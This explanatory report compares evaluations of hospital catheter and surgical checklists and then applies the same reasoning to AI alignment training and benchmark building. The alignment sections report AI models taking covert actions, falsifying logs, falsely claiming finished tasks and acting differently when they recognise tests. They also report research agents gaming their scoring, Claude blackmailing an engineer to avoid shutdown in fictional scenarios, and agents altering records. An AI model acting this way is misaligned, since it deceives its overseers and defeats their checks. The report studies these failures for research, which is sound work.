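| Ontario, surgery | The same hospitals before and after | 101 hospitals, 215,711 operations | Deaths went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent |

A catheter-day is one day on which one patient has a catheter in place. The changes in Ontario were small enough to be due to chance.

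### How much the study designs explain

Three of the four studies compared hospitals with their own past, so they assumed that nothing would have changed without the checklist. The evaluators of river blindness control made the same assumption, but it was justified there because the worm that causes the disease lives for more than a decade. Hospital infection rates can change much faster. If the English evaluators had used the Michigan design, they would have credited the programme with the whole 60 per cent fall in adult infections. Because some units were still waiting to join, the evaluators could see that each new group started at about the level the previous group had reached. Infections caught before patients arrived in intensive care were also falling, although the programme did nothing about those.

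An underlying trend of that kind could explain some of Michigan's success, but probably not most of it. The English rate fell by 60 per cent in 20 months, which at a steady pace is about 13 per cent every three months. Michigan's mean rate fell by 70 per cent in its first three months, from 7.7 to 2.3. Part of that drop may have been chance. Pronovost and colleagues reported that the median unit began at only 2.7, so a minority of units with very high rates must have pulled up the mean, and some of those had probably just had a few bad months. But chance would not have kept the rates down, and *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* found that they stayed low for another 18 months.

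Better-controlled research also suggests that the effect was real. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) cites a trial outside Michigan that allocated hospitals at random. Infections fell by more in the hospitals using the programme than the general trend would explain. The paper also cites a comparison of 95 Michigan hospitals with 364 others in the region, which found that deaths in hospital fell further in Michigan, although deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly.

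Study design is less help in explaining why the two surgical results differ, because both teams used before-and-after comparisons. The Ontario study was far larger and included hospitals that had not volunteered for research. Its odds ratio for death was 0.91, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. The checklist may therefore have prevented up to about a fifth of deaths, or none, but it is very unlikely to have produced the near-halving suggested by the eight-hospital results. If the drop in the death rate from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent was real and due to the checklist, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months. The figures do not justify many readers' conclusion that the Ontario study proved the checklist did nothing.

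In a later trial with a stronger design, described in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) randomised the order in which surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals started using the checklist. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 per cent, but that fall could have been due to chance. So researchers with a proper comparison can still find a large benefit from a well-run introduction in two hospitals, and weak studies can't explain all of the difference between Ontario and the other places.

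### Improvement already under way

English hospitals had been under pressure to reduce infections for most of a decade, and inspectors could enforce a code on infection control. The Department of Health had promoted almost the same catheter practices since 2007. One consultant told the researchers that the only thing Matching Michigan added to his unit's practice was wearing a hat. Units that joined the programme started with about half of Michigan's original infection rate.

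In Rogers's terms, the programme and the earlier government campaign were alternative causal strands, since either could persuade staff to follow the five practices. As with the maize training where fertiliser already worked well, a small added effect in England is quite good evidence that the Michigan approach was less needed there, but weak evidence that it had stopped working.

The comparison with waiting units may also have hidden part of the programme's effect. The tools were on a public website from the start, and staff in units due to join later had good reason to begin early. If they did, the programme helped improve the units that evaluators were using to estimate what would have happened without it. The evaluators did not measure what the waiting units had adopted, so nobody can say how much of the effect, if any, was hidden.

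Hospital units did not measure infections consistently. Doctors find a bloodstream infection by sending a blood sample to the laboratory, and in a check of 17 units, the number of samples ranged from about 5 to 40 per 100 patient-days. A unit that takes few samples will miss infections and look safe. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* reports that specialists from several disciplines responded by forming a group in 2011 to create a standard national surveillance system. The paper gives the system's first six years of results, starting in April 2017.

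Even accurate infection counts mean little over a short period. An average English unit had about 177 catheter-days a month. At the starting rate of 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, it would average 0.65 infections a month, and by chance it would have none in about half of its months. A doctor who took a month without infections as proof that the unit had no problem could easily be wrong.

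Programmes in other countries offer some evidence on whether the approach works elsewhere. *Trends in the epidemiology of catheter-related bloodstream infections* reports that a programme in 192 Spanish intensive-care units halved the risk in 18 months. Israel's national programme is more informative because researchers also tracked other bloodstream infections. According to *Impact of intensified prevention measures on rates of hospital-acquired bloodstream infection*, catheter infections in all 29 of the country's medical-surgical units fell by 72 per cent, from 7.4 to 2.1 per 1,000 catheter-days, between the first and last phases of the programme. Other bloodstream infections fell by 36 per cent. If that smaller drop reflects general improvement, catheter infections fell by much more than general improvement would explain. The comparison is rough, because better catheter hygiene might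 also have prevented some of the other infections.

### What staff did with the list

While Matching Michigan was running, Dixon-Woods, Leslie and their team spent about 910 hours observing 19 English units, 17 of which were in the programme, and interviewed 98 staff. Staff in only eight of the 17 realised that somebody was supposed to go through the checklist during the insertion rather than fill it in later. Only two units used it that way consistently.

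Hardly anyone used the checklist, but the observers found that staff in most units, including the two that had not joined, washed their hands, used chlorhexidine and covered the patient properly. They had learned these practices without it. Poor use of the checklist therefore can't explain England's falling infections, though it may explain why some units with bad habits kept them. One junior doctor described putting in catheters wearing only gloves, because the consultant did it that way and would make the day miserable for anyone who objected.

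Dixon-Woods and colleagues sorted the 17 units by how much staff credited the programme with changing their work. The programme had transformed one unit. Staff in five others said it had strengthened improvements they were already making. It had little impact in the remaining eleven, and for many of these the main result was a new system for collecting data.

The transformed unit had not known that its infection rate was high. The figures shocked the staff, and a young consultant formed a group of doctors and nurses to lower the rate. At first they chose senior nurses as observers because senior nurses would be more willing to interrupt. The consultants also had nurses watch them do insertions, so that trainees could see that the rules applied to everyone. The unit reported that its infection rate fell to zero.

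Elsewhere, the same kind of figures discouraged change. Some units dismissed a high rate as bad data, and others took a low rate as a reason to change nothing, even where they had not counted carefully. Measurement can create a feedback loop, but its direction depends on the people involved. In the transformed unit, measurement led to efforts that lowered the rate, and the lower rate encouraged more effort, whereas the loop never started in units that distrusted the numbers.

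The Ontario study had no observers in the operating rooms. Hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations, but they could have reported this whether the team stopped to talk through every item or a nurse ticked the boxes afterwards. The English observations make it reasonable to suspect that boxes were often ticked afterwards in Ontario too, but they don't show how often.

### Why Michigan worked

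In *Explaining Michigan*, Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues (2011) describe as a myth the popular account that a simple checklist saved lives in Michigan. They compare hospitals that copy only the checklist to the islanders in Richard Feynman's cargo cult story, who built a runway and a wooden control tower and waited for aeroplanes to land.

The first of six reasons given for the project's success is that units felt they had to join. Forty signed up at the start, and others followed as they heard about it. Eventually the project covered 85 per cent of the state's intensive-care beds, and by then staying out would have looked odd.

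The units then became a community. Staff joined weekly conference calls in the early weeks and met every six months at residential workshops of up to 500 people, where teams told one another how they had dealt with awkward colleagues. The organisers had not planned all of this. A cocktail hour, wristbands and T-shirts listing every hospital came later, as did much of the informal contact between units.

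The third reason is that the leaders persuaded staff to stop treating infections as an unavoidable part of intensive care. They told the story of Josie King, an 18-month-old girl who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection. They also showed that some units had far lower infection rates than others, which suggested that not everyone was already doing the best they could.

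The checklist comes in under the fourth reason, which concerns work at the bedside. It reminded doctors of the steps, but it also gave nurses the authority to correct them. In most hospitals a nurse who interrupts a doctor in the middle of a procedure is breaking the rules of etiquette. A list backed by strong evidence, which the unit had written for itself, made the interruption part of the nurse's job. (The project let each unit design its own form, as long as it kept the five practices.)

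Fifth, every unit received its infection rate each month with anonymous figures for the other units, and nobody wanted their unit to rank last. Finally, the leaders were willing to apply pressure. If a unit failed to send its data, they contacted the hospital's chief executive and, if that failed, asked the unit to withdraw from the project. They told nurses to call them if a doctor refused to stop. No nurse ever called, but some found that threatening to call was enough. A few doctors rang to complain that the project was stirring up revolution among the nurses.

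England had few of these conditions. A government agency ran the programme, and many staff assumed the agency would use their figures against them. Each group of units attended two training events and did not meet again. The conference calls ended because so few people joined them. Staff also had no dramatic discovery to share, because they thought they had already solved the problem.

This explanation fits both programmes well, but that is weaker evidence for it than it may seem. Dixon-Woods and colleagues developed it after the Michigan project had ended, two of the five authors had led that project, and nobody had done fieldwork in the units during the project. According to the later English study, Michigan may not have worked in the way they describe. England also had both weaker social conditions and less infection to prevent than Michigan, and either difference could have produced a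 smaller effect.

Comparing units within England removes some of this difficulty, because they all had the same agency, training and national history. The transformed unit had the determined leadership and the cooperation between doctors and nurses that the theory would predict. But it also started with a high infection rate, so it had the most room to improve. To separate the effect of leadership from that of the starting rate, researchers would need units with equally high rates and different leadership, and a sample of 17 is too small to include many.

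### Where the complexity lies

A five-step checklist led to very different results, even though it looks simple. Writers on health research disagree about what is complex in such a case.

Glouberman and Zimmerman treat complexity as a property of the problem. By their test, preventing catheter infections is close to following a recipe, because nobody seriously doubts that the five practices work and will keep working. Persuading a whole unit to carry them out on every patient, even at night or with a hostile consultant, is a different problem, and success in one hospital gives less assurance of success in the next. Their scheme can therefore classify the same checklist in two ways, depending on which problem one considers.

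The UK's Medical Research Council, in its first guidance on complex interventions in 2000, instead judged complexity by the intervention itself. Moore, Evans and colleagues (2019) explain in *From complex social interventions to interventions in complex social systems* that the guidance contrasted programmes of many components with "simple" treatments such as a single drug. On this view, a checklist alone would be simple, and the full Michigan programme, with its workshops, data and equipment carts, would be complex. Zimmerman's objection about rockets applies here, because something with many parts may be complicated rather than complex.

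Penelope Hawe, Alan Shiell and Therese Riley located the complexity in the setting. In 2009 they proposed that researchers treat an intervention as an event in a system, an attempt to change relationships, displace old habits and redistribute resources among people who will respond. On this view, the same checklist is a different event in a unit where the consultant invites correction than in one where he forbids it. Timing matters too. Moore and colleagues give the example of laws against smoking in public places, which were introduced after evidence about second-hand smoke had changed public opinion and then helped prepare the way for bans on smoking in cars with children. Michigan's units encountered the checklist as something new, whereas English units encountered it two years after it had become official policy.

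Of the three views, this one best explains the English results. But every intervention takes place in some system, so an evaluator who accepts this view might have to call everything complex, as Mowles does. Moore and his co-authors avoid this by treating complexity as a matter of degree. In one trial, family doctors briefly encouraged patients to attend a weight-loss service. Moore and his co-authors place this trial at the simpler end because what the conversation needs to work probably varies little from place to place. They also argue that an evaluation need not be complex merely because the system is, and that no study could investigate every part of a system.

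Mark Petticrew, a public health researcher in London, took a more radical position in a 2011 editorial, *When are complex interventions 'complex'? When are simple interventions 'simple'?* He argued that simplicity and complexity are perspectives researchers adopt for practical purposes, depending on their question, rather than fixed properties of interventions. A researcher asking whether a checklist reduces infections on average can treat it as a simple thing that a unit either has or lacks, but has to treat it as complex when asking how it changed relations between nurses and doctors.

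That is right about what an evaluator needs to describe, but it goes too far if it means that the question settles everything. The question determines which complexities an evaluator can safely ignore, not whether a hospital has them. The English consultants who overruled their nurses did so regardless of what anyone was asking. An evaluator who asks only about the average can leave them out and still get a correct average, but anyone who uses that average to forecast the result in another hospital will be wrong if the consultants there are different.

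The Medical Research Council replaced its guidance in 2021. Petticrew was one of the authors, and the new version finds room for most of the rival positions. Skivington, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *A new framework for developing and evaluating complex interventions*, write that complexity can come from the intervention, for instance from the number of parts or the skills that staff need, and also from the way it interacts with its setting. They then ask researchers to choose among four perspectives according to what people already know and what they most need to find out. Their own illustration is a vaccine. Applied to the catheter checklist, the four would look like this:

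| Perspective | Question | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Do the five practices prevent infection when staff follow them every time? | Trials under close supervision |
| Effectiveness | Do infections fall further in ordinary units that join the programme than in units that don't? | Trials that randomise whole units or hospitals |
| Theory-based | Why did one English unit change completely and eleven hardly at all? | Observation, interviews and comparison of units |
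| Systems | How do staff, managers and the programme adapt to one another over time? | Repeated observation across the hospital |

The perspectives overlap, and a single study can use more than one. Skivington and colleagues accept that broader questions tend to get less certain answers than narrow ones, and they advise choosing the question most useful to decision-makers. This is sensible, but decision-makers often need the narrow answer. A health minister deciding whether to pay for Matching Michigan again would mainly want to know how many infections it prevented.

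### Measuring the average and explaining the variation

The catheter studies show why neither kind of evidence could replace the other. Suppose the programme cut infections by 80 per cent in the one English unit it transformed, by 20 per cent in each of the five it helped, and not at all in the other 11. If all 17 units began with the same number of infections, the average reduction would be (80 + 5 × 20) ÷ 17, or about 11 per cent.

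The whole programme recorded 884 infections acquired in intensive care. If half of them were expected in units with the programme and half in a comparison group of equal size, chance could easily produce a difference of 13 per cent in either direction. A trial of that size would probably have reported no significant effect, and it would have been a poor guide for the unit where infections fell by four-fifths. A larger trial could have measured the 11 per cent accurately, but it still wouldn't have shown why the benefit was so concentrated.

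The observers, by contrast, could describe how the transformed unit changed but could not show that the programme caused its lower rate. They relied on what staff believed, visited each unit for a limited time, and could not verify the infection figures. A unit with an unusually high rate is also likely to improve somewhat by chance. Only a comparison with similar units outside the programme could have accounted for this chance improvement.

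Evaluators could have combined the two by choosing at random which units joined first and placing observers in some units from both groups. The observers would have recorded whether waiting units were already copying the programme, which was the main uncertainty in the English comparison. The evaluators could also have tested their account of leadership and teamwork by writing down, before the results came in, which units they expected to improve, then checking whether those units did better than the rest. Carol Weiss, an American evaluation scholar, recommended a similar mixture. Her list of evaluators' tasks, reproduced in *How to study improvement interventions*, starts with describing what went on in the programme and checking how closely it followed the plan, then moves to comparing recipients with non-recipients and ruling out rival explanations.

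Studying the process may also change the logic model. Mills, Lawton and Sheard (2019), in *Advancing complexity science in healthcare research*, drew a conventional one for a project in which staff on six English hospital wards used patients' comments to improve care. Halfway through, they found that it no longer described what was happening. On one ward, researchers did work that a manager or a patient representative did on another. The researchers coached staff more where morale was low, and early improvements made later ones easier. Mills and his co-authors replaced the diagram with one meant to help the people running the project assess each ward and adapt to it. They partly acknowledge the drawbacks of such a flexible model. It gives less precise instructions and, because it fits almost any version of the project, is harder to contradict with evidence.

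Researchers have to arrange the observation before a programme starts. The Michigan team could not afford a process study, so the best available account of why the project worked depends largely on what its leaders remembered.

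## Training a known failure out of a model

Alignment work aims to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. Some of it resembles the Michigan catheter project. Researchers identify a failure in a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude), measure how often it happens, train the model further and measure again.

A language model produces text by running a prompt through billions of numbers, called weights. Its developer first adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting text from books and the internet, then trains it further to shape its behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies examples of good replies and adjusts the weights to make similar replies more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to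 make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. To remove a known failure, researchers collect prompts that provoke it, count how often the model fails, train the model with one or both methods, and count again on prompts kept out of the training.

If the work succeeds, the results chain is:

training method → lower failure rate in tests → adoption by a developer → safer behaviour in use

### Teaching models not to act covertly

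OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, tried to train scheming out of models. Scheming is their term for a model pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing something else. They published the work in September 2025 as *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, and OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) gives the main results.

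Nobody can observe a model's agenda directly, so the researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. OpenAI describes some of the tests in a follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). In one, the model has recorded measurements above a permitted limit and can falsify the log to avoid a penalty. In another, it receives an impossible programming task and can falsely claim to have finished it.

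The researchers trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to read a short written policy and reason about it before acting. The policy forbids covert actions and strategic deception. It also tells the model to report violations, and to refuse and alert someone if it cannot comply. OpenAI hoped that a model reasoning from stated principles would apply them in unfamiliar situations, whereas punishing bad behaviour might only teach the model to hide it better. The researchers tested this in more than 180 situations, grouped into 26 evaluations, which other researchers had built separately with different methods and uses in mind.

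| Measure | Before training | After training | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions by o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 97% |
| Covert actions by o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 97% |
| Deception on prompts resembling real chats | 31.4% | 14.2% | 55% |

OpenAI measured the result in the last row differently and warns against comparing it directly with the others. Even so, the reduction was much smaller on the prompts closest to ordinary use, and OpenAI says it does not fully understand why. One possible reason is that the trained models had become better at recognising tests.

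### An automated researcher and 28 human ones

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find such training methods themselves. It covered ten failures: sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), deception, hallucination, power seeking, social bias, privacy violations, concealing uncertainty, being tricked into obeying harmful requests, obeying instructions hidden in a document, and exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants.

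For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed methods, trained a small model for about half an hour at a time, and sent it to a separate program for scoring. They could read one another's results, and they continued for up to 48 hours. Their aim was to improve three to five benchmarks at once, a benchmark being a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

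share of gap closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

The starting score on one hallucination benchmark was 0.577, so a method that raised it to about 0.79 would close half the gap to 1. Chen and colleagues then combined the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark using a geometric mean, which is lower than an ordinary average when progress is uneven. For example, closing 90, 90 and 10 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks gives an ordinary average of 63 per cent but a geometric mean of 43 per cent. If a method closes none of the gap on one benchmark, its overall score is zero.

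Agents had to describe each method in writing before they saw its result. A monitoring program rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers, and the scoring program disqualified any that significantly harmed general ability. The researchers also hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents.

According to Anthropic, the agents' methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. On all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on the hidden benchmark, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On nearly every failure, the methods reduced bad behaviour in Petri, an auditing tool in which another AI model generates new situations and converses with the model under test.

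For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. Chen and colleagues carried out the proposals and scored them the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human proposal both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability.

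Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not see a score and try again. The agents' figure is also inflated because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would still be about 8 points above the true value. Some agents tried to exploit this random error by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, including 26 with such resubmissions, but none of the 39 became a reported method. Chen and colleagues add that their human participants may not have been the strongest in the field, since researchers at leading AI companies have more time and resources.

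Anthropic's summary makes Claude's advantage over human researchers look larger than it was. It compares the 85 per cent of the gap that Claude closed on deception with 20 per cent for humans, but the human figure is the average of six researchers' proposals. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did 20 per cent better than the best human proposal, which would mean that proposal closed more than 60 per cent of the gap.

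Training against each of the ten failures also made the models worse at following detailed instructions. For five of the failures, scores fell by 9.5 to 12 points. These methods still passed the check on general ability because it had too few test questions to detect falls smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

### The untrained copy as a counterfactual

Both experiments had a better counterfactual than the evaluations of river blindness control and the hospital checklists. A model is a file, so researchers can keep an untouched copy and give it the same tests as the trained one. No drought or earlier government campaign affects the comparison, so any difference between the two models' test results, apart from chance, is the effect of the training.

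Researchers can find out which part of the training reduced the failure by training more copies of the model, each with one part left out. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues did this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), while training Claude not to blackmail, sabotage or frame people in fictional dilemmas. Their best training set was conversations in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical problem. The rate of misconduct was 19 per cent when they left out the step in which Claude revised its draft replies to fit Anthropic's written principles. Leaving out a step that improved the prompts gave a rate of 2 per cent, about the same as with the full procedure.

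The approach also helps with adoption. A developer will use a method only if its effect survives the rest of training. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

Nobody appears to have classified this chain in print, so the labels below are this report's own. They are based on Rogers's definitions and on Glouberman and Zimmerman's question of whether one success makes the next more likely.

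| Link | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training method → lower failure rate in tests | Complicated | Finding a method takes expertise and many attempts, but success carries over to larger models. |
| Lower failure rate → adoption by a developer | Complicated | The method must survive later training, be affordable and leave other abilities intact, all at once. |
| Adoption → fewer common failures in ordinary conversations | Complicated | Developers can forecast the rate before release and check it afterwards. |
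| Adoption → fewer failures that a model might hide during tests | Complex | Testing affects the behaviour it measures, and training on the results may strengthen that effect. |

The first link is close to simple once somebody has found a method, because applying it takes half an hour on one processor. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already used a different automated agent to reduce sycophancy, political bias and one kind of trick request, which is more evidence that success carries over. The label for adoption is less certain, because Anthropic was adopting its own researchers' methods, which is easier than persuading a competitor, and because adoption also involves feedback if companies respond to one another's choices.

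The bottom two rows describe the same step in the chain, but they differ in whether a test still measures what the model would do when nobody is testing it. Distance along the chain therefore doesn't explain the last label.

### When the test changes the behaviour

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated alignment research could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing failures that have benchmarks, so that they could judge whether a method works by its score. Even with flawless benchmarks, this protection depends on the score meaning the same thing before and after training.

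An improvement in tests may not carry over to real use, because a model may recognize that it is being tested. This is called evaluation awareness, and researchers usually look for it in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. OpenAI and Apollo found that covert actions became more common when they removed passages about testing from the chain of thought, and rarer when they inserted them. They also found that the anti-scheming training made models more aware of being tested.

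A calculation shows how far this could mislead an evaluator. Suppose a model acts covertly in 20 per cent of situations when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 35 per cent of tests, researchers will measure a rate of 13 per cent. If training only raises recognition to 98 per cent, they will measure 0.4 per cent, although the model will behave exactly as before in use. The rates measured for o3 before and after training were also 13 and 0.4 per cent. Training probably did improve o3's behaviour in use, however, because deception also fell by about half on the realistic chat prompts.

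A model can become more aware that it is being tested even when nobody is training it on alignment. OpenAI's follow-up on o3 found that during a stage of training meant only to make the model more capable, the share of alignment tests in which it wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. That stage included no alignment tests. A developer who gives each new model the same tests therefore can't assume that the results are comparable, because awareness of being tested can change as the models improve.

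OpenAI describes how this could become a feedback loop. Developers turn misconduct they catch in use into new tests, then train against those tests. A model that misbehaves only where it expects no monitoring would escape this process, so each round could favour such models. OpenAI presents this as a risk and has not shown that it has happened.

Evidence from a later model is less clear. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 acted covertly in 2.46 per cent of cases, against 5.12 per cent for o3, and showed awareness of alignment testing in about 14 per cent. Apollo Research had first reported that GPT-5 acted covertly less often when it showed such awareness. On re-analysis, the pattern came from differences between test situations. Some situations produced little awareness and many covert actions, but within a single situation the two were mostly unrelated.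 A stricter definition of deception also cut the covert rate in the impossible programming task from 57 to 2.1 per cent, which weakened the original pattern.

Apollo's result does not overturn the earlier finding. Apollo compared answers that happened to mention testing with answers that did not, and a model may mention testing more when it is thinking harder about an ethical conflict. The earlier researchers edited the chain of thought, which avoids that problem, but they did so on older models. Apollo says it would like to repeat such an intervention on GPT-5.

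Both approaches rely on what the model writes down. In the log-falsification test, a version of o3 from before safety training reasoned about graders or oversight in 54.9 per cent of cases and misbehaved in 95.2 per cent. The released version did so in 2.7 and 0.7 per cent of cases, respectively. OpenAI says it cannot yet tell whether the model learned to be honest for the right reasons or learned to leave this reasoning out.

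### Evidence from use and from later models

Neither experiment tested its trained models in ordinary use. For other failures, developers have compared test results with real conversations. OpenAI reported in GPT-5's system card, the safety document published with the model, that the default model did nearly three times better than its predecessor on test prompts for sycophancy. In early measurements, sycophancy fell by 69 per cent in real conversations with free users and 75 per cent in those with paying users. The similar results suggest that the improvement carried over to real use, but they do not show which training method caused it, because the two models differed in many ways. OpenAI also says that an update in October 2025 reduced inadequate replies to people in distress by 65 to 80 per cent.

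OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a more systematic way to connect tests with use. Researchers take recent conversations and replace the old model's last reply with one written by the new model. They use the results to forecast how often the new model will misbehave, then check the forecast after release. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts for 20 kinds of bad behaviour in advance. Across several releases, half the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate, although the worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

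The method also largely avoids evaluation awareness. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations as tests and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones, compared with almost all of the traditional tests. These results are why the link is classed as complicated where failures are common. The method cannot measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and researchers still need a readable chain of thought to detect some kinds of failure. Outsiders can try the method with public chat records, but OpenAI found that these records predicted real use least well for technical work and for tasks in which a model acts as an agent.

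Later models also bring new failures and do not always improve on earlier ones. GPT-5.1 sometimes used a web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search, a behaviour OpenAI has since added to its deception tests. When OpenAI simulated its own employees' use of coding agents, GPT-5.5 showed more misaligned behaviour than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

Anthropic's work on blackmail shows how an evaluator could mistake a better test score for a general improvement. Anthropic had found that models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to prevent a shutdown. It first trained Claude on about 10,000 examples of good conduct in scenarios much like the test, which reduced misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples in which Claude also explained its values reduced it to about 3 per cent. Training on conversations about users' ethical problems achieved as much with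 one twenty-eighth of the text, and led to better results in broader audits.

According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the test for this kind of misconduct. The earliest zeros are weak evidence, because Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test. Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. They avoided scenarios like the test when training later models, so the later zeros are stronger evidence. But Anthropic has since found other misconduct in simulated workplaces, including agents that altered records, hid a change to a program or mislabelled a transcript.

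A randomised trial could measure how a training method affects common failures in use. A developer would randomly send some conversations to a model with the extra training and others to one without it, then have graders compare the replies. If a failure occurred only once in 100,000 conversations and the training halved that rate, the developer would need about 4.7 million conversations in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, assuming the graders recognised every failure. If the trained model had instead learned to hide its misconduct, the graders would miss more of its failures, and the developer would see an improvement that had not happened.

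## Building a benchmark

Researchers who train a failure out of a model usually start with an existing benchmark, but someone has to build it first, and whoever pays for that will want to know what difference it made. An accurate benchmark changes nothing if developers ignore it. Developers may also work hard to raise a score that measures the wrong thing.

For a benchmark meant to make AI systems safer, the results chain is:

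test items → developers report their scores → developers work to raise them → safer systems in use

An item is one task or question with a rule for scoring the answer. Nobody appears to have published a classification of the stages of building a benchmark either, so the labels below are new. They use the same criteria as the labels for training out a failure.

| Stage | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
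| Writing and checking items | Complicated | It takes expertise and several reviewers, but they can find faults, fix them and use what they learned on the next set. |
| Getting developers to report scores | Complicated | Several companies have to run the same test in the same way, but anyone can check which of them do. |
| Using the scores as a target | Complex | Developers' efforts to raise a score change what the score measures. |
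| Making systems in use safer | Complex | The effect depends on how companies respond to the scores and to one another, and people find uses that nobody planned. |

The label for reporting is the least certain. A developer has more reason to report a score if competitors report it. This is a feedback loop, but it works in much the same way for every benchmark.

### Screening the items

The benchmark with the best-documented history is SWE-bench Verified. It measures coding, not safety, but OpenAI used it in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for tracking dangerous capabilities, to help judge how far a model could act on its own. Faulty items that make a model look less capable than it is could make the risk rating too low.

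The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of bug reports and requests that programmers had already dealt with in 12 open-source Python projects. The model reads a report or request and edits the project's code without seeing the tests. A scoring program then runs one set of tests that should pass only if the problem is solved, and another that checks that nothing else has broken. The edit must pass every test in both sets.

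Programmers wrote those tests to check one particular fix, so they can reject other correct fixes. In one item from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the test required a warning with the exact wording the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not read.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 items. Three developers separately rated each item's description and tests from 0 to 3, and OpenAI discarded the item if any of them gave a 2 or a 3 or reported another major fault. The developers flagged 38.3 per cent of the items for vague descriptions and 61.1 per cent for unfair tests, and many had both faults. OpenAI discarded 68.3 per cent of the items in total and kept 500 of the roughly 540 that remained.

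The screening raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 16 to 33.2 per cent, with no change to the model. The new set had a larger share of easy items, but scores also rose among items of similar difficulty, so removing faulty items probably explains much of the increase. The screening seems to have removed some usable items too. If GPT-4o solved a third of the good items, and these made up 32 per cent of the original set, they account for about 10.5 of its original 16 points. The other 5.5 points must have come from the discarded items, which means it would have solved about 8 per cent of them. OpenAI itself said the filter was probably overzealous.

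Scores also depend on the software that lets a model search files and run commands. On an easier version of SWE-bench, GPT-4 solved 2.7 per cent of the items with one such system and 28.3 per cent with another. An evaluator comparing two models therefore needs to know that both used the same software.

### What a score of 81 per cent meant

The best reported score on SWE-bench Verified reached 74.9 per cent about a year after its release, then rose only to 80.9 per cent over the next six months. To find out whether the models or the problems caused the slowdown, OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) gives the results as percentages, from which readers can calculate the numbers of problems.

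| Fault | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on details that the description leaves open, such as the name of a function | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features that the description does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| All faults | 59.4% | 82 |

In one example of the second fault, a single code change in a mathematics library had fixed three bugs. The item described only one of them, but its tests covered all three.

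The 138 problems are 27.6 per cent of the set, and the 82 faulty ones are 16.4 per cent. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had earlier been confident that only 5 to 10 per cent of the items were flawed, because project maintainers had accepted every original fix and three people had screened every item. The true share of faulty problems could exceed 16 per cent, because OpenAI did not audit the 362 problems that o3 solved reliably. The tests for those problems evidently accept at least one solution, but some may also accept wrong ones.

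If all 82 faulty problems were impossible, an honest model could score at most 83.6 per cent. The best score was less than three points below that, so the benchmark could hardly distinguish a very good model from a better one.

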